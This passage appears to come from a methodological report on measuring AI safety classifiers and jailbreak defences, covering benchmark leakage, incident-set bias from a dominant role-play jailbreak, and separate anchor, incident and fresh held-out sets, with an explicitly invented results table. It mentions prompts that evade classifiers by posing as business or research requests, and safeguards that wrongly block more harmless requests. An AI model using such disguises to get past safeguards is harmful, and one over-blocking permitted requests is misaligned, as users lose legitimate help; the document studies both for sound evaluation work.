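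Large drops in accuracy on new prompts are easy to find but hard to interpret. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open safety classifiers on public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but got only 33.8% on the new ones, behind at least four other classifiers. One possible explanation is that the public prompts leaked into its training data. But the new prompts also disguise requests as business or research, which few of the public ones do, and some labels are debatable. For example, one prompt that evades the classifiers asks what protects against social engineering, which many policies would allow.

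*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. A public detector got a perfect F1 score on a set that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 unseen prompts, which the paper treats as evidence of memorisation. But those 200 prompts come from a benchmark of plain harmful and harmless requests, so a detector trained to recognise attack techniques could score zero on them without having memorised anything.

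### When one jailbreak dominates the set

An incident set reflects what people report, which may differ from what attackers do. Easy jailbreaks spread quickly and generate many reports, while a skilled attacker has no reason to report anything. Bounties also attract more reports about the subjects they pay for.

Suppose an incident set has 1,000 tasks, of which 800 come from a popular role-play jailbreak and 100 from each of two other incidents. The new safeguards block 95% of the role-play tasks and 60% of the others. The average is 88% over all tasks, but 72% if each incident counts equally. The developer could instead weight incidents by severity or by how often they occur in live traffic. Any of these can be reasonable, but the developer should choose one before seeing the scores and use it for both versions.

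Focusing on the latest popular attack can also undo older progress. *Dynabench* warns of "cyclical progress", in which models lose what they learned in earlier rounds because people concentrate on one weakness. It recommends testing on every past round and on any good fixed test set, perhaps with less weight on older rounds.

### Reporting three sets separately

The developer should report three scores and never average them together:

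- The anchor set stays the same from year to year. It samples the whole written requirement, and nobody selects its tasks according to which system fails them.
- The incident set contains tasks from confirmed incidents up to a stated date.
- The fresh held-out set contains new attacks that testers wrote after both versions were finished, without filtering them through either one.

The tester runs the old and new safeguards on all three, with harmless requests alongside each. The grader also has to stay the same. When Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol on following instructions, the newer model was 3.9 points worse under strict grading but only 0.04 points worse under a grader that ignored small formatting differences. If the tester saves every answer, a new grader can mark the old answers even after the old model is no longer available.

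An anchor set shows whether a low score comes from the system or from the selection of tasks. *M-GATE* (2026) introduced a test of language skills with the hardest grammar questions it could find, and models did little better than chance on them. It then ran 541 ordinary questions and concluded that the models could generally detect errors and that the low scores came from the selection.

Ming and colleagues report their results in nearly this format. Between Sangfor's original classifier and its sixth update, the average F1 score rose by about 40 points on the six incident sets, 18 points on the three sets of reproduced attacks, and 1.5 points on the public benchmarks. A reader who saw only the incident scores would have inferred a much larger general improvement.

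The next table shows a full report with invented figures. The tester ran the old safeguards again after choosing the incident tasks.

| Test set | Harmful tasks | Attack success rate, old → new | Harmless requests | Wrongly blocked, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor set, unchanged since January 2025 | 1,000 | 4.0% → 3.8% | 1,000 | 1.0% → 1.1% |
| Incident set, up to September 30, 2026 | 400 | 61% → 6% | 400 | 5% → 12% |
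| Fresh held-out set, written in October 2026 | 500 | 14% → 9% | 500 | 3.0% → 4.6% |

The attack success rate on the incident set fell by 55 points, so the fix works on the reported attacks. The old safeguards' rate is 61%, not 100%, because some tasks had passed the selection runs by luck. A developer that compared the new safeguards with the selection runs could have claimed a much larger improvement.

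The 5-point fall on the fresh set is the best estimate of how much the update helps against new attacks. If the tasks are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but could be small. The change on the anchor set is well within what chance could produce, so there is no sign that the update damaged older protections, though the tester should check each category separately.

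The new safeguards also wrongly block 12% of the harmless requests that resemble the incidents, up from 5%, a rise too large to be chance. Some of the fall in successful attacks may therefore come from stricter blocking rather than from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. The tester can check this by adjusting the new classifier's threshold until both versions block the same share of harmless requests, then comparing the attack success rates again. Peng and colleagues similarly set their retrained classifier's threshold to try to match the original system's refusal rate.

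The new version had a lower attack success rate than the old one on both sets. If the developer had published only one number per release, the old version's from the anchor set and the new version's from the incident set, the rate would have appeared to rise from 4% to 6%.

The testers have to write another fresh set of tasks before the next release. Once the developer has trained on the October tasks or used them to choose between fixes, those tasks no longer measure how the safeguards handle attacks the developer hasn't seen, though they can still serve as regression tests.
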